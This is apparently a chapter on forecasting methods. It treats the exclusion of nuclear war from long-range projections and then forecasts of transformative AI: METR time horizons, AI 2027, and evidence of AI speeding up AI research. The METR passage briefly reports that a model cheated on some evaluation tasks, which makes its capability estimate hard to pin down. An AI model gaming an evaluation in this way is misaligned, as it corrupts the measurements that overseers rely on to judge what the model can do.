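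The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published forty emissions scenarios in 2000. It covered a wide range of futures but excluded what it called "disaster" scenarios. World output grew about tenfold or more by 2100 in all forty. Climate researchers later replaced these scenarios with five "shared socioeconomic pathways". Average incomes rise even in the pathway that describes a century of resurgent nationalism and regional conflict.

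The Commission on the Year 2000 had done much the same. Daniel Bell wrote in Daedalus that America's relations with the rest of the world were perhaps the most important source of social change and certainly the hardest to predict. He thought the Second World War and the Cold War had changed American lives more than anything else in the previous twenty-five years. But although Kahn and Wiener listed a growing capability for mass destruction among their trends, nobody used it in the standard world they gave the Commission.

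### Reasons for leaving it out

Davis's population forecast could leave out nuclear war and still be useful to a school board, because wasted classrooms would hardly have mattered after a war. For the same reason, planners can ignore war in any decision where it would make all the options about equally worthless and none of the options would change the chance of it happening. A port's choice between two sizes of crane meets both conditions. A choice between keeping all of a country's vaccines in the capital and spreading them over ten towns fails the first, because the vaccines might be needed most after an attack had destroyed the capital. A choice about whether to buy missiles fails the second, because buying them could change the chance of war.

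Forecasts that exclude war are also useful for comparisons. A government can estimate the effect of a carbon tax by comparing forecasts of emissions in 2050 with and without the tax. Nuclear war would change both figures enormously, but including it in both forecasts would only make the effect of the tax harder to see.

Another reason is that nobody can forecast the aftermath well. In 2022, a group led by the climate scientist Lili Xia estimated that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could starve more than two billion people, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory calculated that a smaller nuclear war between the same countries would hardly change the climate. The two groups assumed different numbers of bombs, but much of the dispute is about how much soot would rise high enough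 to stay in the air for years.

The aftermath of more limited destruction may be easier to predict. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found in 2002 that most Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War had regained their relative size within about fifteen years. But those cities had help rebuilding from the rest of Japan and a rich occupying power, which a country that lost all its large cities at once would not have.

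### What Tetlock's study tested

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* may seem to add to the evidence that experts forecast war poorly. In it, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. In 1997 he asked 34 people which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. He also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. He treated the 11 who had written about nuclear weapons or their spread as experts on the subject. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points.

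Tetlock and his coauthors used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. Proliferation experts scored better than the others at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons (0.034 against 0.057), but experts on borders did no better than the others at predicting border changes.

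The proliferation experts had also given lower odds of nuclear war, averaging 5 percent for the first ten years and 11 percent for twenty-five, compared with 13 and 18 percent among everyone else. Since no war came, they scored better on this question too. Tetlock and colleagues then rescored the answers as if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The experts did worse in that case, scoring 0.85 to the others' 0.73, where lower is better.

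They called this reversal "a logical truth". If the event happens, whoever gave it lower odds must score worse. A forecast of 5 percent scores about 0.90 (0.95²) and one of 13 percent scores about 0.76 (0.87²), where a higher score is worse. The study is a warning about experts who all dismiss the same danger. It provides no evidence about how well they could forecast the world after a war, because Tetlock had not asked anyone to suppose that a war had happened and predict what would follow.

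### Snow's certainty and Schelling's taboo

The British novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist, told American scientists in December 1960 that if enough states made enough nuclear weapons, some were "going to blow up, through accident, or folly, or madness". In that speech, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, he said scientists knew this with "the certainty of statistical truth". He expected it to happen within ten years at most if governments failed to agree on limits and the arms race spread.

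In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) remembered this warning as a claim that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their arms. That is more extreme than what Snow said in the speech, because a bomb can explode by accident without starting a war. Both versions were wrong. The world's nuclear arsenals roughly doubled during the 1960s, and no nuclear weapon exploded by accident or in war. The closest event was probably the crash of an American bomber over Spain in 1966, when the conventional explosives in two hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium without causing a nuclear explosion.

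Snow's reasoning was partly sound. Even a small annual chance of an explosion makes one almost certain eventually, if the chance stays the same every year. But how long that takes depends on the size of the chance. For an explosion to be 99 percent likely within ten years, the annual chance would have to be about 37 percent, and Snow had no evidence for a figure that high. The total chance may also stay well below certainty if the annual chance keeps falling. If the annual chance were 1 percent for ten years and then halved every decade, the chance that an explosion would ever happen would be about 18 percent.

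Schelling thought that a convention of treating nuclear weapons as different from all others, whatever their size, had reduced the chance of their use. In 1953 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained of this "taboo" and wanted to get rid of it. Two years later President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets, just as one would use a bullet. But by 1964 President Johnson denied that any nuclear weapon could be conventional and pointed to nineteen years in which no country had used one. Schelling thought this record was part of what made breaking it such a serious step.

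Schelling saw signs of the same convention in the Soviet Union. Soviet officials insisted throughout the 1960s that any war in Europe would be nuclear, yet the country spent heavily on aircraft to drop non-nuclear bombs there, which would have been useless in such a war. It later accepted a humiliating defeat in Afghanistan, and as far as he knew, no one publicly discussed using nuclear weapons.

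Fear of retaliation can't fully explain why nuclear weapons weren't used in cases like Afghanistan, where the enemy had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald built on such cases in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), comparing American decisions about Japan in 1945, the wars in Korea and Vietnam, and the Gulf War of 1991. She found no taboo in 1945, a growing one in Korea and Vietnam, and by 1991 a taboo so strong that officials hardly considered using nuclear weapons. Schelling emphasized the usefulness of a clear line that everyone can recognize, while Tannenwald put more weight on moral revulsion and on years of protest by citizens and by governments without nuclear weapons.

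Other evidence suggests the nuclear taboo is weaker among the public. For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a sample of Americans about an imaginary war with Iran. Most respondents approved of dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to save the lives of 20,000 American soldiers, even when it would kill two million civilians. Survey respondents bear none of the consequences, so they may be more willing than a president to use the bomb. But the result counts against the view that voters would punish any leader who broke the taboo.

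Schelling acknowledged that non-use might have been "stunning good fortune", and said the convention was "not guaranteed to survive". He also didn't know whether it would recover if someone broke it. People might be so horrified that the convention became stronger, or they might conclude that small nuclear weapons were effective and start using them regularly. In the second case, breaking the convention would sharply raise the annual chance of use, so a forecaster should not treat the years as independent.

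### What 81 years can show

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in war between August 1945 and October 2026. For 81 years without use, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/83, or about 1.2 percent, of use in the next year. This count starts just after the two uses in August 1945. Including 1945 as one year with use raises the chance to 2/84, or about 2.4 percent.

A forecaster can also ask how high the annual rate could have been without making 81 quiet years very surprising. If the rate is *r*, then

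*chance of 81 years without use = exp(−81 × r)*

This falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 3.7 percent a year. The record therefore excludes rates above about 3.7 percent with 95 percent confidence, but not lower ones. A rate of 3 percent, which would make another use more likely than not within twenty-four years, is still compatible with the record since Nagasaki.

Some of the years without nuclear use were also more dangerous than others. President Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen reported that Kennedy put the odds of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. This was a guess, but Kennedy knew more about the crisis than most people who have estimated the odds since. If one in three was right, and there was no risk of nuclear use at any other time, the average rate over the 81 years was still about 0.5 percent a year.

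Some philosophers discount the record further because anyone who can examine it must have survived. If a thousand worlds each had a 5 percent chance every year of a war that would kill everyone, about 16 would remain after 81 years, and forecasters in all 16 would look back on a perfect record. But if there were also a thousand worlds with an annual chance of only 0.1 percent, about 922 of those would remain. Nearly all the surviving forecasters would then live in the safer worlds, so survival would be some evidence of safety. Philosophers still disagree about which comparison is right. The dispute matters less for nuclear weapons than it first appears, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors to record them, just as people survived to record the two bombings in 1945.

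Experts' estimates add information that a count of years leaves out. The averages that the proliferation experts gave Tetlock in 1997 imply a rate of about 0.5 percent a year over 10, 25 and 100 years, and nearer 0.7 percent over 50. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 paper *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* surveyed 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. It asked about a much worse event, nuclear weapons killing more than ten million people by 2045. The median specialist put the chance at 5 percent, or about 0.25 percent a year, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent, or about 0.05 percent a year.

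It is hard to say which group to believe. Tetlock and colleagues found that people who thought nuclear deterrence was robust had been more accurate about nuclear war than people who thought it fragile. But accuracy here only meant giving low odds to something that didn't happen. Someone who put the chance at zero would have scored perfectly, whatever the true risk was.

### The cost of the assumption

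A projection that assumes no nuclear war covers only the futures without one. If the rate is *r* a year and the projection runs for *T* years,

*share of outcomes covered = exp(−r × T)*

At 0.5 percent a year, this gives 86 percent for thirty years and 61 percent for a hundred. The other rates give the following results:

| Basis for the rate | Event | Rate per year | Covered over 30 years | Covered over 100 years |
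|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 99% | 95% |
| Nuclear specialists, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | 0.25% | 93% | 78% |
| Proliferation experts, 1997 | Any use in combat | 0.5% | 86% | 61% |
| Laplace's rule, 2026 | Any use in war | 1.2% | 70% | 30% |
| Highest rate not excluded | Any use in war | 3.7% | 33% | 2% |

Experts' estimates suggest that the exclusion is modest over thirty years, but over a century its size depends heavily on the choice of rate, which no evidence settles. The United Nations projection to 2300 ran for almost three hundred years, so even at 0.5 percent a year it covered less than a quarter of the possible outcomes.

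The size of an event matters as much as its rate. A nuclear war that killed ten million people would kill little more than a tenth of one percent of the world's population, and the UN counted almost twice as many deaths from Covid-19. Such a war could make a forecast of trade or alliances wrong but leave a forecast of world population almost unchanged. So a demographer who uses the rate for any use of a nuclear weapon will overstate how many outcomes the projection misses.

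Excluding war doesn't always make a forecaster overconfident. According to the summary volume of the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), there is an 80 percent chance that the world's population will peak during this century. A war that killed billions would very probably cause such a peak, so including such wars would raise the figure. But including them would lower the chance that the population in 2100 falls within a forecast range, because many of the wars would push it below the range. Future births are another large uncertainty. Ten years earlier, the UN had put the chance of a peak at about 30 percent, and it raised the figure mainly because births had fallen faster than expected in some of the largest countries.

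Excluding the worst uses matters most when people pay now for benefits that come much later. Suppose a flood barrier costs a city $60 million and would provide $100 million in benefits unless a war happens first. If the chance of war is 0.5 percent a year and all the benefits come in thirty years, they are worth $86 million on average, ignoring interest, and the barrier is still clearly a good purchase. If they come in a hundred years, they are worth $61 million, so the barrier barely pays for itself. The economist Nicholas Stern allowed for extinction in this way in his 2006 review of climate policy for the British government. He reduced the weight of future benefits by 0.1 percent a year, which implies about a 10 percent chance of extinction in a century.

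### Inventions that arrive with their worst use

The rates above apply to weapons that people have had for decades. In 1945 the United States used the atomic bomb three weeks after first testing one. A forecaster who foresaw the bomb but assumed no one would use it would have been wrong almost at once. Schelling's convention took years to develop, after people had seen what the bomb did to two cities.

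In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (inventions that do good) or some shade of gray (inventions that do both good and harm). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. Bostrom thought people had avoided drawing one mainly by luck, and he noted that they cannot undo an invention once they have made it.

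Bostrom's main example changes the physics of the atomic bomb. He asked what would have happened if anyone could have released the same energy, without uranium or plutonium, by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. If a million people could do this, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing it in any given year, the chance of at least one attack in the first year would be 63 percent. Deterrence works on a few governments that want to survive, but it would do little to stop a million individuals, some of whom want to die.

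Bostrom hypothesized that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless they greatly strengthen their institutions. He had in mind much more effective policing and much stronger global cooperation, and accepted that both would be dangerous in themselves. He claimed only that nobody had good grounds to be confident that the hypothesis was false, not that it was true.

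The best reply draws on the physicist David Deutsch, who follows Popper. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argued that all evils result from a lack of knowledge, and that societies have perished because they didn't learn fast enough to solve their problems. If so, the urn is misleading, because each ball people draw changes the ones still inside. A quick way to make vaccines, for example, makes some deadly viruses less dangerous, turning black balls gray. A society that slowed its research to avoid black balls would also lose inventions that might have protected it.

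Deutsch's argument is a good reason not to treat inventions as independent draws, but it doesn't show that the protection will come first. Nobody has found a defense that would make Bostrom's version of the bomb harmless, and a society might not have long to look for one. The disagreement is over whether attack or defense will usually be easier, and the answer probably differs by technology.

To estimate the risk from discoveries of this kind, a forecaster multiplies the chance of a discovery that upsets the forecast by the chance that it leads to catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that an upsetting discovery comes once in fifty years and that one in twenty of them leads to disaster at once. The rate of such disasters is then 0.1 percent a year. Because there is no lag to subtract, every year of the forecast counts, which gives a risk of about 3 percent over thirty years. The figure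 of one in twenty is little more than a guess, because no discovery has yet caused such a disaster, but a forecaster who leaves it out is assuming that every future discovery will allow time to adapt.

### Recording what the forecast excludes

A forecaster can decide how to treat the worst-case capability by following a few rules:

1. **Exclude it if the decision would be the same either way.** This is safe when the catastrophe would make all the options about equally worthless, when none of the options affects its chance, and when the forecast is fairly short. At 0.5 percent a year, the excluded share reaches 10 percent after about twenty-one years.
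2. **Add a separate probability for longer forecasts, and whenever the client wants to know how likely a result is overall.** The forecaster can leave the projection itself unchanged and report the chance of catastrophe beside it.
3. **Forecast the catastrophe directly if the client's job is to prevent it or to cope with it.**
4. **Exclude only what the data lack.** A trend measured since 1950 already reflects many ordinary wars, and allowing for them again would count them twice.
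5. **Define the event by its size and place.** Keynes's "no important wars" covered a war that his forecast of incomes survived.

The forecaster should say in the statement which of these they did. For the health ministry, it might read: "We assume that nobody will attack this country with nuclear weapons before 2045. The chance that someone will use one somewhere in the world by then may be about 9 percent, based on a rate of 0.5 percent a year, and the chance of an attack here is lower. We have not estimated how much heart surgery people would need after an attack." The country's emergency planners would need a different forecast, one that assumes an attack and estimates how many hospitals would still be working.

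## Forecasting transformative AI: assumptions about future research

The health ministry wrote down its assumptions about new drugs and war. By carrying the past rate of change forward from 2036, it also assumed, without saying so, that medical researchers would keep making discoveries at about their usual pace. Forecasters can usually assume this without much risk, but not when they forecast **transformative AI**, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AI that can do research could change how fast people discover everything else, including better AI.

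Older forecasts of AI are now mostly of historical interest. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Davidson's 2021 estimate deliberately left out what AI systems could already do. Masrani called it nonsensical to predict artificial general intelligence within fifty years. Forecasters in 2026 have far more evidence, and they disagree mainly about what human and AI researchers will learn next.

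### What current forecasts hold constant

*AI 2027*, published by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company. By March 2027 the company's AI programs better than any human, and by the end of the year it far surpasses people at every intellectual task. *AI 2027* starts from measured trends, such as the growth of computing power, and then assumes that AI speeds up progress. In the story, AI makes research on algorithms 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and about 25 times as fast by August 2027. The story also includes a few specific future discoveries. For example, the company gets a model to pass information to itself in a richer form than words, which researchers at Meta had tried on a small scale in 2024.

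The AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, now uses a mathematical model and revises its dates several times a year. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", which the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In that update, Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Their timelines shortened slightly again in August 2026.

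In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as *AI 2027*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and expected its economic effects to take decades. Researchers have to invent a method, companies have to build products on it, people have to adopt the products, and organizations have to rearrange their work. Faster discovery speeds up only the first of these steps. This is Ogburn's lag argument with better reasons for the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that discovery was speeding up as much as it seemed. The number of AI papers was doubling in less than two years, but they thought researchers were concentrating on the same few ideas.

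In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", and that if someone built and deployed it soon, the result would not be normal. A large part of their dispute is therefore about whether researchers will soon find out how to build it. If nobody does for thirty years, both groups expect those decades to look much like Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast.

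In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its standing panel of experts about AI timelines. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050. To meet the definition, an AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

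| Forecast | What it holds constant | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Trends in computing and AI performance, until AI itself changes them; no long halt to research | Steady-rate, with the rate rising as AI does more of the research |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | The speed at which people and organizations change | Steady-rate for new methods, with a long lag before they have large effects |
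| FRI's expert panel | Whatever each member chooses | None in common |

The panel's median is hard to interpret because the experts had no common baseline. If one expert thinks present methods will soon stall and another expects AI to take over research next year, a median of 2050 may match neither forecast.

None of these milestones is by definition transformative AI. An automated coder, for example, is a capability whose effect on society depends on a chain of further steps like the ones Ogburn traced.

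### What the trend delivered

Most current forecasts rely in part on a measure from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems. The AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*).

The measure is a model's **time horizon**, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how researchers calculate it:

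1. They pay skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and record how long each task takes.
2. They have an AI model attempt each task several times.
3. They fit a curve that gives the model's chance of success for each length of task.
4. They read off the length at which the chance is 50 percent.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The model itself usually takes much less time. Its chance of success also varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

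*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Kahn said people neglected this kind of chart because it looked naive. The chart also avoids Schon's objection about switching measures, because METR chose its measure and kept reporting it.

Extending the trend of time horizons doubling every seven months would have underestimated progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. At that rate, the best models would have reached about 3.3 hours a year later. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours.

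The estimated doubling time depends on where the trend starts. In January 2026 METR (2026) added longer tasks and revised its estimates, which gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Poleg, using METR's results to April 2026, gives about 188 days over the whole record and 129 days since 2023. In a three-year forecast, the horizon grows by a factor of about 57 if it doubles every 188 days, but about 5,000 if it doubles every 89 days.

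An early 2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that the faster trend would slow in 2026 or 2027, a period that still has a year left. Companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of their computing, it could no longer grow faster than the total. Popper would have approved of the method, because the post stated a condition under which the trend would end.

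### Where the measurements run out

METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. A model's score at the top of the range therefore depends on so few tasks that one success or failure can change it greatly.

Cheating makes a model's time horizon even harder to measure. METR found in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks, so the estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider any of these estimates robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or between four and five doublings.

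Equal distances on the chart also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose as expected. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid growth in the middle of the record, but not the growth since, which came beyond 30 minutes.

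In November 2026 METR published a suite with much longer tasks. The report, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays *MIT Technology Review*'s account that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where success depended on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and Kapoor said he wasn't surprised.

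In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared METR's trend and *AI 2027* with OpenAI's figures on work inside the company. He found that the length of real research task that AI completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either implied. This is the right comparison for a social forecaster, since society uses AI for real work. But the figures cover four months at one company, and staff may give harder tasks to better models, which would hide some of the improvement. It is safest to read METR's trend as describing well-specified tasks that a computer can mark, so a forecaster needs a separate reason to apply it to other work.

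### When research speeds itself up

Extending a trend assumes that whatever drove it will continue. If AI begins to do the research, the driver itself grows. A small model, adapted from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, shows when this leads to faster and faster progress:

*new knowledge per year = constant × research effort^a × existing knowledge^b*

The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps. The exponent *b* measures whether existing knowledge makes the next discovery easier or harder. If people supply all the effort, it grows only when someone hires more researchers. But suppose that AI supplies part of it and that better knowledge makes better AI, so that effort rises in proportion to *existing knowledge^s*. Then, with the number of people and computers fixed,

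*new knowledge per year = constant × existing knowledge^(b + a × s)*

The outcome depends on the total exponent, *b + a × s*. Suppose that a field starts with 100 units of knowledge and adds 10 in the first year, so that it grows by 10 percent. By the time it has 400 units, its progress looks like this:

| Total exponent | New knowledge per year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 units | 5% |
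| 1 | 40 units | 10% |
| 1.5 | 80 units | 20% |

Growth speeds up if the total exponent is above 1, stays at 10 percent if it is exactly 1, and slows if it is below 1. AI can still make a difference when growth slows. With an exponent of 0.5, the field still makes twice as many discoveries a year as it did at the start, but each adds less in proportion to what people already know.

The exponent can also change over time. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing to zero, the total would fall only by half. Progress would be very fast for a while and then stop until someone improved the other process. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an AI to a robot that picks only the low apples.

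### Estimates of the feedback in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to find out which side of the threshold AI research is on. They counted knowledge as algorithmic efficiency. If researchers learn to train an equally good model with a third of the computing, efficiency has tripled. They measured capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation runs roughly as follows:

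1. Efficiency tripled each year, but the research effort behind it, in staff and in computing for experiments, also roughly tripled each year.
2. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index.
3. If AI alone is to keep efficiency tripling each year, those seven points must triple the research effort. That works out at about 15 percent more effort for each point, compounded continuously.
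4. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Its engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is about 9 percent a point.

If each point raises effort by 9 percent, seven points would multiply effort by about 1.9, but the feedback loop requires a factor of 3. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback wasn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seemed to be strengthening.

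The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The fourfold gain is probably too high, because it comes from a survey of people judging their own work, and engineers' work is only part of research. But 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful, so the latest points may be worth more. The calculation also leaves out revenue. Better models bring in more money to spend on computers, so progress could accelerate even if the research loop alone would fade. Two of the researchers behind the paper wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

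More direct evidence came in November, after METR's staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the main measurement was that benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

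Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026), and including every developer's models gave only 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help others go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Outsiders can therefore treat the doubling as the judgment of a careful group with good access, but they can't reproduce it.

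A doubled rate is compatible with the finding that the feedback can't yet sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why with an analogy to epidemics. A disease spreads by itself only if each patient infects more than one other person on average, but a hospital can still fill up quickly if infected travelers keep arriving. Similarly, AI research can go fast because companies keep adding people and computers. The feedback can also cross the threshold before anyone sees a change in speed.

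Nobody can say with much confidence which side of the threshold AI research is on. By October, Anthropic employees using its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. Replacing 4 with 12 in Cunningham's calculation gives 15.5 percent a point, almost exactly the threshold. The true result must be lower, since the internal model was more than 16 points ahead, and METR considered these polls very weak evidence. A forecast of whether progress will sustain itself shouldn't come so close to depending on a poll in an office chat program.

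In September 2026 more than twenty researchers, including the machine learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a joint paper on the pace of AI. *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, a report in the Brazilian magazine Exame, says they wrote that under some tentative extrapolations AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. In May, Clark had gone further and given a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Even if these dates are right, they concern what AI could do, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that complete automation doesn't guarantee an acceleration. Automated researchers will slow down too if each discovery is much harder than the last.

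### How the forecasts have done so far

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project scored its own predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*. METR's report on Anthropic then suggested that AI progress was speeding up earlier than in the scenario. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that a doubled rate of progress by October 2026 was several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The comparison is loose, because *AI 2027* forecast the speed-up in algorithmic research, while METR estimated the speed-up in capabilities, which also depend on computing power.

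Kokotajlo's forecast dates have moved later and then earlier again since April 2025. Revising them is reasonable if the evidence changed, but the model behind them leaves a lot to judgment. In one discussion, members of the AI Futures Project attributed much of the difference between their dates to "vibes" about where progress in coding agents leads. The model is useful for making such assumptions visible, but a change of a few months in its dates doesn't mean much.

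The economic predictions in *AI as Normal Technology* have held up well. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest for the AI companies themselves, where a short lag in adoption matters most. Anthropic can use a new model in its own research without persuading a cautious customer or waiting for an old factory to wear out, so the lag there may be a few weeks.

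FRI's experts have mostly been too cautious about benchmarks, and the institute has said that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Nobody will be able to check a median forecast of 2050 for decades. In August 2025, a smaller study, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, asked whether the growth of effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, which is a narrower question. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. Nobody has measured a tripling, but one leading company's rate of improvement doubled within fifteen months, which makes those odds look low. Mowshowitz adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

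### Can anyone predict research results?

If AI could predict which experiments will work, laboratories could skip many of the others, and research would speed up even without more researchers. Several teams have tested whether AI can make such predictions.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether human experts and language models could tell which of two competing ideas from AI papers had scored better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, the experts were right 48.9 percent of the time, no better than chance. The team's model, trained on thousands of earlier pairs and given a search tool for papers, was right 64.4 percent of the time. On 35 unpublished ideas, it scored 63.6 percent. Leading models without this training did no better than chance.

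People and machines have both done better at predicting results in neuroscience. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2025), Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues gave human experts and language models two versions of a study's abstract, one with the real finding and one with an altered one. The experts picked the real version about 63 percent of the time and the models about 81 percent.

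Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that the 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and that Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Anthropic was evaluating its own models, but the direction of its result agrees with Wen's.

All these tests offered a choice between options that somebody had already written down, as with the coin and the digit of pi. None required a model to name a discovery that nobody had thought of, so they don't affect Popper's argument. They are relevant to the growth model, though. If a laboratory must choose between two approaches a hundred times, it will try the worse one first about 50 times if it flips a coin, and about 36 times if it uses a predictor that is right 64 percent of the time. That saves a useful amount of work, but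 it won't make research ten times faster on its own. METR's judges also found that models which choose fairly well between given options could not yet produce a useful new test.

### Vinge's wall and a century in a decade

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought forecasting would fail altogether once machines became more intelligent than people. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it appeared before 2005 or after 2030. Humans solve problems much faster than natural selection does because they can test ideas in their heads, and Vinge expected superhuman minds to bring a similarly large speedup. He called the result a point "where our old models must be discarded", and wrote that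 science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

If Popper was right, no one has ever been able to predict the content of future science. Vinge goes further and claims that the rest of a social forecast becomes impossible too. Most social forecasts rely on people's habits changing slowly, and forecasters could no longer rely on those habits if something other than people made the important decisions.

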